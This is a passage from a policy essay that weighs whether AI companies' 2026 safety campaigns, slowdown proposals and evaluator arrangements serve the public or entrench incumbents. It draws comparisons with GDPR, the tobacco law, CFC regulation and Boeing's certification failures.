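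| SB 1119 | Age checks, audits, time limits, alerts to parents, possible liability | Signed, September 2026 |

OpenAI probably gained most in January, when the strictest proposal left the ballot. SB 1119 also let it keep its teenage users, whereas a law Newsom signed the same day makes social media companies remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or bar those users from their platforms. In its letter, OpenAI had praised SB 1119 for recognising that "AI is not social media" and for preserving teenagers' access to chatbots. The company could also comply more easily than many competitors, because ChatGPT already had parental controls and automatic protections for teenagers.

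Families did better than they would have under the measure that OpenAI first proposed. They got audits, time limits and a law that can hold companies liable, and legislators can amend the law by the usual majority. The groups that opposed the ballot measure deserve much of the credit for keeping amendments that easy.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI tried to use a safety campaign to get rules it could accept, which fits the weak-rules claim. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI succeeded, because the final law was stricter than its first offer. Gizmodo suggests another motive, pointing out that Altman heads a company that sells age verification. But nobody has shown that the business influenced the proposal, and age checks were an obvious thing to include in a law about children.

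The coalition is an extreme case for the dependence claim, since one company paid for everything. Yet groups left or refused to join once they learned this, which suggests that company money had limited power over advocates with other sources of funding. The case also fits badly with the distraction claim. OpenAI campaigned on a harm that was already happening, so a company can seek influence over safety rules without changing the subject to extinction.

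### A call to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The tools would make a slowdown possible but would not commit anyone to it. Many of the signers probably owned shares that could lose value in a slowdown, so their warning is harder to dismiss as self-serving than one from a campaign group that raises money by appealing to fear.

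Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) lists the essay's three proposals. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would commit to common rules. Third, the United States and China would coordinate their development of AI models. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, without waiting for competitors. Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Axios later reported that Hassabis had also backed the call.

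The companies also wanted relief from antitrust law, which restricts competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat them as a cartel even if they did it for safety.

A company has an honest reason to want such an agreement. Suppose that releasing a model early earns Anthropic $10 billion if OpenAI waits, and that waiting costs it $10 billion if OpenAI releases early. OpenAI faces the same choice. Each will release early if it can't rely on the other to wait, even if both would prefer that neither did.

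But a joint delay could also be profitable. The companies could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on training new ones, while customers waited for better products. An agreement meant for safety would cover only the training of more capable models, leave the companies competing on price, and have a public body supervise it. If the companies asked for a broader exemption, the cartel explanation would become more convincing.

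### Two objections that point in opposite directions

Sacks rejected the request the next day. By then he had left his job as White House AI adviser, but he still chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to. He also told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. In a CBS News interview, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

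Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anybody's permission. Anthropic could delay its next model tomorrow, and its preference for a rule that covers everyone is at least convenient for it. But Sacks told the companies to agree with each other, which antitrust law might forbid. A delay would clearly avoid that problem only if each company chose it independently, and in the example above neither company would.

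Liability, the alternative he prefers, needs no licensing office and doesn't make newcomers wait for approval. It also has a precedent in the EU, which Constantin notes will treat software as a product under strict liability from 9 December, so injured people won't have to prove negligence. This could work well for ordinary harms but not for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model did $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic, which is worth $1.5 trillion, could pay for at most 30% of it. A company's shareholders would therefore tolerate more risk than the public should.

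Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks the government should do more. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his worries, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry decide how to police itself. He says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require its competitors to do the testing and auditing it already does.

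Karpf's most detailed criticism is of the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf argues that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies or their investors pay them as much as engineers, they will depend on the industry's money. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron before the energy company collapsed.

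Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms answer part of Karpf's criticism, since an evaluator who finds a serious fault can now tell the public, but not his point about enforcement, because no law makes either company continue.

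Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could use its existing powers more aggressively. It has begun to do so. Axios reported in October that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives as part of an investigation into AI safety. Anthropic warned investors that this could be costly.

Amodei asked for much more from government in his second essay, in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

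This weakens Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, and it goes beyond anything Anthropic already does. Sacks thought it made matters worse, and Axios reported that he called the November plan "regulatory capture". If a critic uses that term both for rules that companies write themselves and for laws that could stop those companies, nothing a company proposes could count as evidence against the accusation.

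### Safety researchers against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the firm "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The statement's organisers point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

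People with such different aims can't all have signed for the same reason. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop building stronger models, while an accelerationist may want to discredit the company that does most to promote regulation. The statement is therefore good evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but poor evidence of what its signers want done.

It is also some of the best evidence against the dependence claim. Safety groups might receive some of the shares that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away, yet the organisers attacked the company just before the sale that would set the price. The organisers may also have had a competing interest. Hendrycks, the organisation's director, became an adviser in 2023 to Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic, but that tie doesn't explain why hundreds of other people signed.

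The dropped commitments matter more than the list of signers. A company might well abandon a promise to pause because it thinks pausing alone is pointless, and ask instead for a law that binds everyone, as Amodei did nine months later. But a company that had used the promise for publicity would also abandon it once it became inconvenient. Either way, the voluntary commitment gave the public little protection, as critics of self-written rules had said all along.

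### A limit that everyone could measure

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would first have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Critics are likely to doubt Brockman's sincerity because he had spent the year helping to fund political committees that oppose most regulation.

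An agreement of this kind needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gave each a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2. A limit would therefore be a minimum, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before training a model to score below it. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is a single number.

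Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make the model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, so their models could grow more dangerous while staying within the limit.

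Either company could be choosing a measure that suits it. A limit on text prediction would restrict a developer that relies on better prediction more than one that relies on reinforcement learning, but outsiders don't know enough about the companies' training to say which would benefit. Whether Kaplan's objection is correct depends on technical evidence, whichever company benefits. He also put Anthropic at a small disadvantage by publishing its figures, since companies usually keep such information from competitors.

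### What the companies have lost and gained

The companies have had some larger setbacks. A June 2026 order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, but it came before the slowdown proposals, so it can't have been a response to them. If officials acted because they believed the company's warnings about its models, those warnings lost it foreign customers, contrary to the publicity claim. If they acted for reasons of trade or foreign policy, the order is little evidence either way. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also given up a planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after disappointing alignment tests, although OpenAI released a successor in November.

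The share offering has to be weighed against these costs. Karpf points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion to investors at about the time Amodei called for a slowdown. It sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion less than ten weeks after the first essay. The warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Investors may have liked the company's reputation for caution, or doubted that any slowdown would happen. According to Fortune, the offering gives public shareholders almost no control, so they can't do much about Amodei's policy proposals.

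The request for antitrust relief is the best evidence in this case for the entry-barrier claim, because such relief would let the leading companies limit competition among themselves. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait is evidence against the claim. A developer far behind the frontier would not have a much stronger model to hold back, while Anthropic would be among the first to stop. If Anthropic were six months ahead of a Chinese competitor that ignored the rule, a 90-day wait would halve its lead. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want China included, as well as a safety reason, since a slowdown in one country may achieve little.

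By 5 December Congress had enacted none of these proposals, so they had not yet created a cartel or blocked any company's release. A legal duty to wait would be much harder to abandon than the promise Anthropic dropped in February, so people who distrust Amodei have more reason than his admirers to want that duty written into law.

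## What rules did to competition in other industries

The American laws on frontier AI date from 2025, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August. Both are too recent for anyone to have measured well whether they keep competitors out. There is better evidence on older laws in other industries.

### Europe's data protection law

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) most closely. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and they have to let people see and delete the data held about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Much of the cost of complying, such as audits and legal advice, is fixed, as it would be for an AI safety rule.

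In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to visit from France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. A week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5.

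To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

On the index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. The index rose because websites mostly kept their biggest suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

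| Market | HHI before the law | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

By the end of the year, advertising was the only one of the four largest categories still more concentrated than before. It was also the one regulators had scrutinised most.

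The reason the effect faded is unclear. Almost every site with European visitors had to comply, so Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to smaller suppliers because they had learned that they could break the law without being fined. If so, stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last.

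*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the rise in concentration as evidence that fits Stigler's thesis that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The rise is weak support for the thesis because it had mostly disappeared within seven months. The thesis is also about regulation that an industry seeks, but Google and Facebook had lobbied to soften this law while the EU was drafting it.

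Other researchers disagree about whether the largest suppliers gained. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites until six months after enforcement of the GDPR began. It found that Google lost less business than its rivals, so it ended up with a larger share of a smaller market. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 publishers for longer, until December 2019, and concluded that the law had not increased concentration. EU publishers used about four fewer trackers each than expected, and the cuts fell mainly on large providers. In a check of 29,735 publishers, however, the reduction was only about one tracker each.

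### Fewer apps and smaller audiences

The evidence that the law hurt small and new firms is stronger than the evidence that it helped Google. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, estimated the law's effect on visits to 6,387 websites. After 18 months, the smallest tenth had lost 21.5% of their weekly visits, compared with 9.0% for the largest tenth. Average losses were still growing as regulators began enforcing the law, so they weren't just a temporary shock from the new consent banners.

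*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring a barrier to entry. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

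From these figures, Janßen and colleagues calculated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32%. That estimate depends on their model of the market and leaves out any gains from better privacy. They also had trouble finding apps that the law didn't affect, so other changes in the app market at the time could explain part of the decline.

Investors also pulled back from EU start-ups. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that the number of deals American investors led in EU start-ups fell by 20.6% relative to deals in American start-ups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13.0%, which was not statistically significant. The declines were largest for new companies and those that relied on data.

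For established companies, the cost seems to have been smaller and shorter-lived. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, estimated that profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms outside the EU that sold to European consumers, while their sales held up. Smaller firms bore most of the loss, which tapered off after a year. Frey and Presidente are cautious about calling the law the cause.

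None of these studies has data from after 2020, so they can't show whether the shortage of newcomers lasted. They also measure costs better than benefits. Johnson's (2023) review of the field, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies report harm to firms, while some report real improvements in privacy that are hard to value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes from this that companies lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, while benefits missing from those accounts have no lobbyists. Studies of an AI safety law would have the same problem, since a disaster that the law prevented would not appear in anyone's accounts.

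The largest companies also received the largest fines. According to Johnson, regulators had issued 1,279 publicly known fines totaling €2 billion by September 2022. Most were for €10,000 or less, but the seven largest were all against Amazon, Meta and Google.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, unlike Google, asked for regulation. It sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States and had supported oversight by the Food and Drug Administration for most of a decade before Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. It had also negotiated over the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group. Its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand.

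They had a point, because the law restricts advertising, which a little-known brand needs more than Marlboro does. Johnson and colleagues cite three earlier studies linking limits on cigarette advertising to greater market concentration. The law also requires FDA permission for new products but let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market. Yandle lists grandfather clauses of this kind among the signs of a bootlegger at work.

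Yet Philip Morris's market share was still about half ten years later, and the market was shrinking. About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and under 12% in 2022. The law wasn't the only cause of the decline, because smoking was already falling, Congress had raised the cigarette tax in 2009, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes. But it did ban fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes and stop companies from calling them "light", a word that had misled smokers about the danger.

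Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, public health researchers who studied Philip Morris's internal documents, concluded in 2005 that the company supported regulation to look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. Those motives are commercial, but they differ from wanting to shut out competitors. Some tobacco opponents thought the law made cigarettes seem government-approved, and objected that it exempted menthol, the most popular flavour. The exemption weakened the law, but Philip Morris wasn't the only company that benefited, since Lorillard sold the leading menthol brand.

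### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. For more than a decade it argued that the evidence didn't justify strict limits. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and the following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in production. In March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

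Some historians think DuPont changed sides because it expected to profit from substitutes. These cost more than CFCs, and DuPont could develop them more easily than most competitors. It had largely stopped research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, which suggests that it saw little profit in them unless the law made customers switch.

Others give more weight to the science and to DuPont's fear of lawsuits and of limits that applied only in the United States. The events of March 1988 support them, because the scientific evidence changed that month while the company's commercial prospects can't have changed much. Early in the month, DuPont's chairman turned down a request from three senators to stop production. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere, the company reversed its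 position.

The public gained from the treaty, whatever DuPont's motive. A scientific assessment backed by the United Nations predicted in 2023 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

### Boeing and aircraft certification

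In aviation, industry influence made oversight too weak. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft, including the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The plane had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual and not to require simulator training, a requirement that would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

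Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed an industry-backed law that extended this delegation. It tightened the rules in 2020. A congressional investigation blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's poor oversight, while the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The investigation and the charge support different explanations, because a company can deceive an agency without having captured it. Delegation can't be the whole explanation either, because flying became much safer during the decades that the FAA had relied on it.

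The METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic are more independent than Boeing's certifiers, because Anthropic doesn't employ them. But they could still lack information that Anthropic hasn't shared with them, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### Why profit is a poor test

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the weak oversight it had wanted ended up badly hurting its business. DuPont, by contrast, stood to profit from a treaty that protected almost everyone. Whether a company gains from a rule is therefore a poor test of capture, which also requires harm to the public. A better test is what the rule would have looked like without the company's influence. A tobacco law without the menthol exemption would probably have saved more lives, but if Philip Morris had joined its rivals in opposing the bill, Congress might have passed nothing.

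Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that entrench incumbents. His examples include comic books and video games, which turned out to be far less dangerous than people feared. But cigarettes and CFCs were as dangerous as scientists said. Which precedents apply to AI depends on how dangerous AI is, so history can't settle the dispute between optimists and safety advocates.

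### How well the comparison fits AI

The data protection law applied even to developers who made apps in their spare time, whereas the data centres behind the leading AI models cost billions of dollars. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the quality management system required for "high-risk" AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher set-up cost is a third of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns €1 million, but less than 0.1% of a €1 billion computing budget. The EU's rules are therefore more likely to keep out a small company selling software for hiring or medicine than a new rival to OpenAI.

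More recent estimates are scarce. In November 2025 the Commission calculated that extending simpler paperwork and other concessions under the AI Act to more small and mid-sized companies would save them at least €225 million a year. That total covers many firms and doesn't show what any one of them pays. Estimates of what California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer are even harder to find, so claims that these laws are ruinous or cost next to nothing are mostly guesses.

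Economists also disagree about how much competition there is for rules to reduce. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes AI as close to a concentrated oligopoly in chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models. The R Street Institute calls the market for models dynamic and contestable, and points out that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Both descriptions could be right, since a few companies can compete fiercely.

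SB 53 and the RAISE Act also differ from the European law in largely sparing small developers, so they shouldn't drive them out the way that law drove out apps. But websites had another reason to drop small suppliers, besides the suppliers being unable to afford compliance. Websites were responsible for what their suppliers did with personal data, and a well-known supplier may have looked like a smaller legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one whose developer has published a safety framework, so small developers could lose customers despite the exemption.

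Open-weight models fit the precedents worst, because regulators can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. By contrast, a developer can remove an app from the store, and the Montreal Protocol worked partly because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs.
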